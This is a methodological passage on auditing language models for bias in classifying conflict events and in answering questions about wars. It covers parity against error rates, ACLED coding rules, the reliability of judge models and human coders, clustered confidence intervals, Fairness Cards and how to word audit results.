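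The least accurate classifier can look the fairest when parity is the only measure. In both countries, Gemma had the lowest accuracy and the parity difference closest to zero. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT's parity difference of −0.058 looks better than AfroConfliLLAMA's −0.116, but only because AfroConfliBERT wrongly labeled other events as attacks on civilians 8.4 points more often when state forces were involved.

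Muki and Owolabi recommend training models for parity between actors. In the Nigerian sample, a model that marked equal shares of state and non-state events would mislabel at least 155 of the 1,000 events (500 × 0.31). AfroConfliLLAMA made only about 30 errors in total.

### ACLED's own rules about state forces

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that parity is better justified when the reference labels are themselves suspect. ACLED's labels depend partly on who acted. Its codebook counts a detention by a rebel group as an abduction, which is a form of violence against civilians, but treats a detention by police through the normal judicial process as at most a strategic development.

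The class also leaves out several ways states kill civilians. If soldiers shoot peaceful demonstrators, ACLED records a protest with excessive force. It records an air strike on a village under explosions and remote violence, and counts civilians killed in crossfire as battle deaths. Some of the difference between 12 and 43 per cent may therefore come from ACLED's definitions rather than from how the two kinds of actor behave.

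Forcing the rates to be equal wouldn't correct this, because it would hide a real difference as well as a false one. A monitoring group that wants to know who attacks civilians should use ACLED's separate column for civilian targeting, which includes the demonstrators and any air strikes whose main or only target was civilians. That column still leaves out people killed in crossfire.

### Mistral's missed attacks

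Mistral's parity difference in Nigeria, −0.323, is almost the same as AfroConfliLLAMA's, but unequal errors account for about 0.07 of it. Mistral found real attacks on civilians 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces were responsible. Differences in base rates can't explain this gap, because the true positive rate includes only real attacks. The sample has about 60 state attacks, so Mistral missed 13 or 14 more of them than it would have if it had found attacks by both kinds of actor at the same rate. An analyst using Mistral's counts would understate violence by the army and police.

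This is good evidence that the labels are unfair to use in a comparison, but it doesn't show that the word "police" caused the errors. Attacks by state forces may be harder to recognise. In one report, a soldier fired at a crowd during local elections and killed a girl, and in another, police attacked a journalist while enforcing a curfew. Mistral labelled both as protests, a mistake that is less likely when a militia kidnaps villagers.

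The same caution applies to Llama. In Nigeria, it correctly identified attacks on civilians equally often for state and non-state actors, but it wrongly labeled other events as attacks more often when the actor was non-state, by 17.7 percentage points. This gap may arise because non-state groups are involved in more events that resemble attacks on civilians, such as looting.

Swapping the actor's identity in a report would separate these explanations. Muki and Owolabi mention changing "police" to "unidentified armed group", but the replacements in their word-level results are all other terms for state forces, such as "military personnel" or "government troops". These replacements had no statistically significant effect, but that is little evidence of what happens when a rebel group replaces the army. An auditor who runs the fuller test should use only reports that get the same label under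 ACLED's rules regardless of who acted, which would include the killing of an unarmed farmer but exclude an arrest.

### Battles labelled as attacks on civilians

Muki and Owolabi give names to the two ways of confusing battles with attacks on civilians:

False legitimation rate = attacks on civilians labelled as battles / all attacks on civilians

False illegitimation rate = battles labelled as attacks on civilians / all battles

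Gemma's false illegitimation rate was highest in Cameroon, where it labelled 62 of 339 battles (18.3 per cent) as attacks. Its false legitimation rate there was zero, as it labelled none of the 362 attacks as battles. If Gemma also labelled every real attack correctly, the 62 extra ones would inflate its count of attacks by 17 per cent. In Nigeria it labelled 46 of 409 battles as attacks, and again labelled no attacks as battles.

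The labels don't fully justify the names, because an army can commit war crimes during a battle, and ACLED states that its category of state forces does not imply legitimacy. The rates also don't measure favouritism towards an actor, because neither formula includes one. Gemma overused the label in general, even applying it to a 24-hour curfew in Nigeria's Plateau State. Its false positive rates for state and non-state events did not differ significantly in either country.

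These rates also don't cover every way a label can hide an attack on civilians. Mistral labelled only three attacks in Nigeria as battles and three battles as attacks, so it looks neutral by this measure. But it put most of the state violence it missed into other classes, as with the girl and the journalist. An auditor should therefore count every wrong label for an attack on civilians, separately for each actor.

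### Changing a few words

The study also tested whether loaded wording changes the label. Muki and Owolabi inserted or replaced words in reports that were relatively easy to classify, and compared the results with those of neutral edits, such as changing Monday to Tuesday.

| Inserted or substituted words | Country | Cases | Labels changed | Labels changed by neutral edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
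| "violating human rights" | Cameroon | 6 | 66.7% | 12.2% |
| "engaged" | Cameroon | 6 | 50.0% | 12.2% |
| "brutally" | Cameroon | 42 | 26.2% | 12.2% |
| "using excessive force" | Cameroon | 114 | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| "using excessive force" | Nigeria | 114 | 19.3% | 4.4% |
| "unprovoked" | Nigeria | 114 | 21.1% | 4.4% |

The 66.7 per cent featured in the paper's abstract is four changed labels out of six, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22 to 96 per cent. The six cases seem to be one report shown to six models, because every sample size in the table is a multiple of six. If so, even that interval is too narrow. The Nigerian results for "unprovoked" and "using excessive force" are much stronger, though the 114 cases probably come from only 19 reports.

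Muki and Owolabi infer that the models respond to loaded words differently in the two countries, because these two phrases had a significant effect only in Nigeria. But "unprovoked" changed 16.7 per cent of labels in Cameroon, not far below the Nigerian figure. The neutral edits differed more, changing almost three times as many labels in Cameroon as in Nigeria, so the models may just be less stable on the Cameroonian reports.

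Some of the changed labels may also be correct. ACLED counts severe overreach by law enforcement as an attack on civilians, so "using excessive force" can be relevant evidence. Similarly, "engaged" suggests that both sides were fighting, while "unprovoked" suggests that only one was. Adding a word such as "brutally" to a report that already describes a killing is a fairer test because it changes the tone but not the correct label.

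Asking a model to explain its label is a poor safeguard. Llama's stated reasoning changed in 43 of the 44 cases in which its label changed, but it cited the edited words in only eight. AfroConfliBERT's labels were far more stable, and none changed for Cameroon, but they may not have reflected the meaning of the reports any better. In eight of the 20 reports examined in a separate analysis, a punctuation mark influenced its label more than any other part of the text.

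### Examples in the prompt and further training

The basic prompt listed the six class names without defining them, so the general models had to infer ACLED's rules. All four labeled the looting of two houses by militants in Cameroon as violence against civilians. ACLED's label was strategic development, which few people would guess from the name.

Adding worked examples to the prompt changed the errors but did not reliably remove them. This table gives the results for Cameroon with zero, three and five examples per class. Each cell gives the number of battles labelled as attacks on civilians, out of 339, then the number of attacks on civilians labelled as battles, out of 362.

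| Model | No examples | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 62 / 0 | 22 / 9 | 34 / 7 |
| Llama | 35 / 0 | 19 / 15 | 12 / 13 |
| Mistral | 16 / 6 | 32 / 1 | 36 / 1 |
| OLMo | 14 / 6 | 11 / 6 | 38 / 3 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 4 / 6 |

Examples improved Gemma's results and worsened Mistral's, while OLMo did slightly better with three examples and much worse with five. The paper describes Llama as almost perfectly neutral with five examples because its two error rates nearly match. But with five examples Llama labelled attacks on civilians as battles 13 times, which it had never done without examples. A group documenting atrocities might well prefer the errors Llama made without examples.

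The choice of examples may have contributed. In all five examples of violence against civilians, the attackers are soldiers, police or other security forces rather than rebel groups. Anyone who uses this method should include both kinds of actor in the examples for each class and repeat the test with a second set of examples.

Definitions help more than examples do in a related task. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters could choose among 15 types of action that one party directs at another. The distinctions are fine. For example, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, holding one is a protest and ending one is a concession. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.457 with class names alone, 0.490 with labelled examples, and 0.633 with a full codebook of definitions, examples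 and rules for difficult cases. However, reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2 per cent of the labels, while overall accuracy stayed almost the same. A count for one army could shift in the same way without changing the overall accuracy.

Further training had the clearest effect in Muki and Owolabi's study. AfroConfliLLAMA confused the two classes only four times in Cameroon, compared with 35 for Llama. It also learned ACLED's conventions, including those that treat state and non-state actors differently, so its high accuracy shows only that its labels match ACLED's.

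### What to check before using a model

The largest general model in the study has 7 billion parameters, so its error rates are not a reliable guide to those of the leading models of late 2026. Larger models will probably make fewer mistakes. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the reference labels for sentiment and stance better than any open-weight system. But that paper tested a different task, and the three models had helped to settle the disputed reference labels, which favours them. Better accuracy would not remove the base-rate problem, since even a perfect model would have a parity difference of about −0.31 on the Nigerian events.

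A monitoring group should test the exact model and prompt it plans to use:

1. Use the raw reports that the model will receive in practice, in their original languages, and keep them out of any training data. Have two people label each one independently. On the Reddit posts, agreement between two human coders ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
2. Collect enough real attacks by each side. If the model finds about 90 per cent of them, 280 per side give a margin of error of roughly 5 points on the gap. A random sample can easily include too few, as with the 60 or so state attacks in Nigeria.
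3. Report true and false positive rates for each armed group, and publish the true rates next to any parity difference.
4. Swap the actors, make neutral edits and reorder the definitions, then count how many labels change.
5. Send uncertain cases to people, and check whether one side's events end up there more often. In Cameroon, Mistral was 81 per cent accurate on the 53 per cent of events where its adjusted confidence was at least 0.9, which would leave almost half for people to read.
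6. Check the licence before training a model on an event record. ACLED's *Content Usage Terms* (2025) forbid training or testing AI systems on its data in ways that create a substitute for ACLED or give access to the data, and this applies to academic work too.

With the error rates for each side, the group can also correct its totals. If q is the share of events that the model marks as attacks on civilians, the estimated true share is

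p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the model marks 90 of 500 army events and 215 of 500 rebel events as attacks. In testing, it found 70 per cent of the army's attacks and wrongly marked 5 per cent of the army's other events. For the rebels, the figures were 90 and 10 per cent. Correcting for these errors gives 100 attacks by the army and about 206 by the rebels, so the rebels' total falls from 2.4 times the army's to 2.1 times. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same, so the group should repeat the test when the model, the news sources or the fighting changes.

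## Scoring the answers and reporting the result

An auditor can check a label such as "battle" against an event record, but no record gives the right score for an essay on who was to blame for a war. A person or a program has to score the essay, and different scorers can give different scores to the same answers.

### People, judge models and counts

Researchers usually check other scoring methods against human coding. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) used two human coders to score 504 chatbot answers about Russia's war in Ukraine. The coders recorded whether each answer matched a reference answer, whether it mentioned the Russian version of the event, and whether it rebutted that version. Manual scoring works for a few hundred answers, but Greene and Shapiro, who collected nearly 90,000, argue that it cannot support audits on that scale.

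A judge model can score that many answers with the same instructions each time, but it has its own faults. Guey and colleagues list three known ones: judge models tend to favour the first option presented, long answers and their own writing. In their study, no model scored its own answers.

The cheapest way to score answers is with a program that counts words, phrases or cited websites. Anyone can rerun it and get the same number. However, it would count a link to a Kremlin outlet the same way whether the answer relied on the outlet or debunked it.

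Agreement between scorers depends heavily on what they are scoring. The usual measure is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This table includes figures from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared a person's ratings of chatbot conversations with a model's.

| Feature | Scorers | Kappa |
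|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer mentions the Russian version of an event (*LLMs as information warriors?*) | Two people | 1.00 |
| Which inventors an answer names (Guey and colleagues) | Two models | 0.95 |
| Calls to action (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*) | A person and a model | 0.94 (weighted) |
| Accuracy of an answer (*LLMs as information warriors?*) | Two people | 0.78 |
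| How far an answer acknowledges an inventor, on three levels (Guey and colleagues) | Two models | 0.61 |
| Appeals to morals and values (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*) | A person and a model | 0.58 (weighted) |

Scorers agree most often on things they can point to in the text. An auditor should therefore replace a broad question such as "is this answer fair to Ukraine?" with narrower ones, such as whether the answer names the attacker and whether it gives both sides' death tolls.

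A high percentage of agreement can be misleading when the feature is rare. The two models that Guey and colleagues used agreed on 97 per cent of answers about whether an inventor had been left out entirely, but kappa was only 0.60. Omissions were so rare that two scorers who nearly always answered "no" would mostly agree by chance. An audit should report both the percentage and kappa.

Answers about wars seem harder to score than answers about domestic politics. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), three judge models rated the political stance of answers to two sets of prompts. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.91 for the first set and 0.82 for the second. On the topic of Russia and Ukraine, it fell to 0.60 and 0.72, the lowest of any topic. A judge therefore needs testing on questions about wars even if it did well on domestic topics such as taxes.

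### Four checks on a judge model

*Poli-Bias*, the identity-swap study, used Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge to score each pair of answers for inconsistency, from 0 to 15. It tested the judge in four ways.

The team first showed it every pair in both orders. It gave the same total both times for only 44 per cent of pairs, and the two totals differed by 0.83 points on average. Among pairs where it named a favoured country in both orders, it named opposite countries about 21 per cent of the time. Averaging the two totals removes any steady preference for the first answer, and random differences largely cancel out over hundreds of pairs, though not within a single pair.

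A second judge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, rescored everything. Its averages on disputed pairs were 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude's for every audited model. Gemma, one of the two most even-handed models, would so score at least 4.47 with GLM, worse than the larger Qwen model's 4.16 with Claude. But the two judges ranked the seven models almost identically, with only close neighbours changing places (rank correlation 0.93). Their scores also led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons, including every comparison of disputed with control pairs.

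Two judges can agree because they share a political lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used judges from three companies, chosen to span the political spectrum. The judges agreed closely (0.84 to 0.91), but they placed a deliberately balanced answer left of centre. Scoring a few balanced test answers written by people can reveal a shared lean that adding a second judge would not.

Publishing the results under each judge separately also helps. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) did this for two judges that agreed on 93.9 per cent of labels. Even so, one of Grok's results changed sign depending on the judge, because the judges scored its one-word answers differently.

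For the third check, *Poli-Bias* replaced the countries with "Country X" and "Country Y" in 1,050 pairs, and removed capitals, leaders and other obvious clues. Claude could still identify both countries in about 10 per cent of the real disputed pairs. Its scores fell by 0.25 points on disputed pairs and 0.05 on fictional ones, so knowing the real countries added about 0.20 points. That is about a tenth of the smaller Qwen model's 2.11-point gap between disputed and control pairs, but about 40 per cent of Gemma's 0.50-point gap. The models' ranking did not change.

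Hiding the names had a larger effect on which country the judge considered favoured. Among pairs that had a favoured country, Israel's share fell from 78 to 50 per cent and the United States' from 79 to 54, while Ukraine's fell only from 82 to 72. The judge may be biased about these countries, or the names may have helped it interpret the answers correctly, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. The University of Zurich news page *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* similarly recommends running each evaluation by any judge model twice, once with the source of the text and once without it.

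The last check was blind human scoring. Two master's students in language technology scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. *Poli-Bias* measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average squared difference between two scorers' scores, and D_e is what that average would be if each scorer gave the same mix of scores but assigned them at random.

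| Pairs scored | Between the two annotators | Between Claude and the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 25 chosen at random | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 25 on which the two judges disagreed most | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The best estimate for ordinary pairs is 0.69, but there were only 25 of them, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.34 to 0.81. Claude agreed with the annotators most on framing (0.62) and least on attribution (0.38), so the finding that models assign blame unevenly is less secure than the one about loaded wording. The answers were legal analyses, but both annotators were students and neither was a lawyer, so they could agree with each other and still miss an error that a specialist in war crimes would notice.

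These checks support using the judge for averages and rough rankings. *Poli-Bias* can show that the seven models treat disputed pairs less evenly than control pairs, and that the smaller Qwen model has a larger gap than Gemma. The scores for MiniMax (4.95) and the smaller Qwen model (4.96) are too close to show that MiniMax is more even-handed.

The judge's scores also don't measure an absolute level of bias. Claude might give a 3 to an answer that GLM would give a 5, so a developer who switched judges between versions could appear to have improved or worsened its model. A score doesn't prove that a particular answer is biased, either. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three judges correlated with human ratings at 0.63 across 100 answers. That is enough to follow a trend, but people and judges still differ on many answers. An auditor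 who wants to publish an answer as an example of bias should have people read it first.

People also disagree about exact scores. Amayuelas and colleagues had two English-speaking raters place passages on a five-point political scale. The raters' scores were within one point of each other about nine times in ten, but differed about four times in ten.

### Coders from both sides of a war

Coders from the countries at war can recognise things outsiders miss, such as a slur, a place name that implies acceptance of a territorial claim, or the omission of a massacre that everyone on one side would expect an account to mention. They may also read the same answer very differently from each other.

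No published study appears to have compared how coders from opposing sides of a war score a model's answers. The nearest evidence is *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), in which Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. Lebanese militiamen had entered the camps after Israel's army moved into the city, and the segments dealt largely with Israel's responsibility.

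| Viewers | Bias, from 1 (against Israel) to 9 (for Israel) | Favourable references to Israel | Unfavourable references to Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Israeli (68) | 2.9 | 16% | 57% |
| Neutral (49) | 3.8 | 19% | 54% |
| Pro-Arab (27) | 6.7 | 42% | 26% |

A score of 5 meant fair coverage, so each side thought the news favoured the other. The two groups also disagreed about how many references were favourable, which suggests that asking coders to count favourable references doesn't remove the problem unless the coding rules are very specific. In both groups, viewers who considered themselves better informed saw more bias. The gap may not be the same size for chatbot answers, because these students rated news programmes and sympathised with a side but did not necessarily come from it.

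Later work on American news found similar problems. In *MBIC* (2021), people who shared a political ideology agreed with each other more about which sentences were biased. *In Plain Sight* (2019) reported that annotators sometimes marked statements about a policy they disliked as negative coverage. For example, a liberal annotator might treat a neutral statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as an attack on the politician.

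Opposing sides sometimes agree in their ratings. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both rated nearly all of 24 models as slanted towards the Democrats. Those ratings concerned domestic politics, where the raters had less at stake than people whose relatives are under fire. For a dispute between states, *Debiasing International Attitudes* (2025) asked 50 people which of two versions of a news article better reported objective facts, and divided the results by country of origin. Most picked the version a model had rewritten to be neutral, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference between nationalities.

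Finding coders for a current war is practical. In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives*, Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues (2024) organised 17 teams to label bias and propaganda in posts in five languages, including Hebrew and Arabic, about the war in Gaza. An auditor of model answers could recruit equal numbers of coders from each side and some from elsewhere, hide the judge's scores from them, and publish each group's results separately. Averaging the groups would hide disagreement. If one group scored an answer 2 and the other scored it 8, the average of 5 would suggest a fair answer, although neither group thought it was fair. The evidence of bias would be strongest when even coders from the favoured side judged an answer too kind to their side.

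### How many cases an audit really has

Suppose an auditor invents 40 attacks in a border war between countries A and B, each with stated facts that make it a war crime. The auditor words each attack in five ways and runs each wording five times with A as the attacker and five times with B. That makes 2,000 answers, or 1,000 pairs.

In 180 of the 1,000 pairs, the chatbot calls the attack a war crime only when B is the attacker. In another 100, it does so only when A is the attacker, and in the remaining 720 it treats the two alike. The gap is 18 − 10 = 8 percentage points against B. If all the pairs were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 5 to 11 percentage points, which would look like clear evidence of bias.

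But they aren't independent, because 25 pairs describe each attack. If something about the shelling of a hospital makes the model harsher on B, it will probably do so in most of the 25. The standard correction is

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of pairs per attack and ρ measures how similar the pairs from one attack are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3, D is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2. The 1,000 pairs then contain as much information as 1,000 / 8.2, or about 122 independent ones, and the interval widens by √8.2, or nearly three times. It now runs from −1 to 17 and includes zero. If ρ were 1, the 2,000 answers would amount to just 40 cases.

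An auditor can resample whole attacks to get the wider interval without estimating ρ. A program draws 40 attacks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps all the pairs for each attack drawn, and recalculates the gap. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. *Poli-Bias* used this method with its 61 scenario templates.

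Answers about the same two countries are also related, so *Poli-Bias* repeated the calculation by resampling country pairs (16 disputed and 16 control).

| Model | Gap between disputed and control pairs | Interval, resampling templates | Interval, resampling country pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.69 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| Larger Qwen model | 1.73 | 1.33 to 2.14 | 0.95 to 2.64 |
| Smaller Qwen model | 2.11 | 1.53 to 2.68 | 1.14 to 3.08 |

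Gemma's interval hardly changes, but the larger Qwen model's interval more than doubles in width. The results for both Qwen models depend heavily on how many pairs in the audit include China. All seven models' gaps stay above zero either way. An auditor who writes only about A and B can resample attacks, but one who makes a claim about countries at war in general needs many country pairs.

### Fairness Cards

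Readers need to know about these choices. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) propose in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* that every published fairness result for a generative model come with a Fairness Card, a short standard form that describes how the test worked.

They argue, in part, that generative systems break the assumption behind paired tests, which is that only the identity changes. A model may infer identity from other details, such as a name or a hobby, change its tone or reasoning when the names change, or answer the same prompt differently each time. They still recommend paired prompts, but with fixed and published settings.

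Vladimirova and colleagues illustrate this by asking Mistral Small about two people, Philippe and Elena, one a top manager and the other an assistant. In one version of the question, Elena likes birdwatching and Philippe doesn't like travelling. With little randomness in the output, the model chose Elena as the manager in 50 per cent of answers and Philippe in 26 per cent. With more randomness, it chose Elena in 26 per cent and Philippe in 28 per cent. They describe this as a verdict that flips, but Philippe led by only 14 answers to 13, so Elena's lead disappeared but did not reverse. The model's explanations were also inconsistent. It treated birdwatching as a local hobby in one answer and as a reason to travel in another, and used each interpretation to justify its choice of manager.

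This test also shows the effect of clustering. Each percentage comes from 50 answers but only ten combinations of wording and name order, with five answers each. In the low-randomness test, the share of answers choosing Elena ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the combinations.

In their other demonstration, the test of Qwen 2.5, the verdict depended on whether the model wrote stories or office memos. Across all 3,200 texts, the rate of stereotyped words differed by at most 5 percentage points between any two of the four groups (Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women). But for Muslim men, the rate was 23 per cent in stories and 4 per cent in memos. Across reruns of the same prompts with different random seeds, the highest group's rate ranged from 9.4 to 12.5 per cent.

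The main point holds, but the word list probably exaggerates the contrast. It includes ordinary story words, such as "quiet", "emotional" and "traditional", that often have nothing to do with a stereotype. The memos' rate of 4 per cent is below the 5 per cent warning line, but it is also uncertain. It represents only eight texts out of 200, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8 per cent.

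The card has eight required fields. This one is for the invented audit of A and B:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and system | Chatbot M, version of 2 November 2026, through the developer's programming interface, with web search off. The public app may behave differently. |
| Intended use | Students asking how international law applies to an attack. The results don't cover news summaries or advice to armed forces. |
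| Scope and harm | Unequal judgement and unequal help. The standard is identical treatment of identical acts. Coders from A, B and a third country decide which terms are loaded. |
| Groups | A and B, each as attacker and as victim, with separate results for shelling, detention and air strikes. Two fictional countries serve as a control pair. |
| Protocol | 40 attacks, five wordings, both roles and five runs, in English, at the default randomness setting. This gives 2,000 answers about A and B and 2,000 about the fictional pair. Refusals count as a separate outcome. |
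| Measures and decision rules | Main measure: how often M calls the attack a war crime. Second measure: how often it questions the stated facts. Two judge models score every answer with the names hidden, and six people score 200 answers blind. The audit reports bias if the 95 per cent interval, resampled by attack, excludes zero and the control pair shows no similar gap. The team fixed these rules on 20 October. |
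| Mitigations and trade-offs | The developer's measures are unknown. The team repeats the test with an instruction to accept the stated facts, and checks whether refusals rise. |
| Monitoring | The team repeats the audit for each new version and keeps eight attacks private. |

The last two fields suit a developer better than an outside auditor, who can only record what is unknown and promise to repeat the audit. Vladimirova and colleagues accept a shorter card for academic papers. They also concede that an auditor could fill in every field honestly after choosing prompts that make the model look good, and that the card doesn't settle what counts as harm. For audits of real wars, the card would also need to name the event record, its version, and the authority whose findings the audit treats as settled.

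Describing a judge model takes more than one line. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) offer 45 questions for this in *LLJ Cards*, including which prompts the team tried before settling on one, what the criteria miss, and whose values the criteria embed. They also ask evaluators to disclose their own backgrounds, including nationality, which is especially relevant when the subject is a war.

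### Wording the result

A published result should include the gap, the interval, the standard and the conditions, because newspapers will probably quote it without the card. It should also describe what the model wrote and avoid words such as "prefers" or "hides", which imply a motive that can't be inferred from the model's answers.

For a finding, the auditor of A and B might write:

> Chatbot M questioned the stated facts in 24 per cent of its answers when A attacked B, and in 3 per cent when B attacked A, although the facts were identical. The gap is 21 points (95 per cent interval 13 to 29), compared with 1 point for two fictional countries. By the audit's standard of identical treatment, this is bias in A's favour. The result applies to English prompts with web search off.

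The main measure, with its interval from −1 to 17, calls for a null result:

> Chatbot M called the same attack a war crime 8 percentage points more often when B was the attacker (95 per cent interval −1 to 17). The audit did not establish a difference, because this result is consistent with equal treatment as well as with a gap of up to 17 points against B.

The report should not shorten this to "chatbot M is unbiased". To report equal treatment, the auditor has to state in advance the largest gap that would not matter, say 5 points, and show that the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. The interval here extends about 9 points either side of the estimate, so even a measured gap of zero would not establish equal treatment. To narrow the interval enough, the auditor would need roughly 140 attacks instead of 40.

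A disparity of unknown cause is most likely when the audit concerns real events. Suppose the same team also asks for histories of the war and compares them with an event record:

Chatbot M mentioned 40 per cent of the recorded attacks on A's civilians and 25 per cent of those on B's. Among attacks with similar death tolls, the gap was 12 percentage points (95 per cent interval 3 to 21). Reporters had little access to B's side of the border, so the press covered attacks there less and the record may understate their severity. The audit cannot separate these causes from unequal treatment by the model, so it reports the gap as a disparity rather than as bias.
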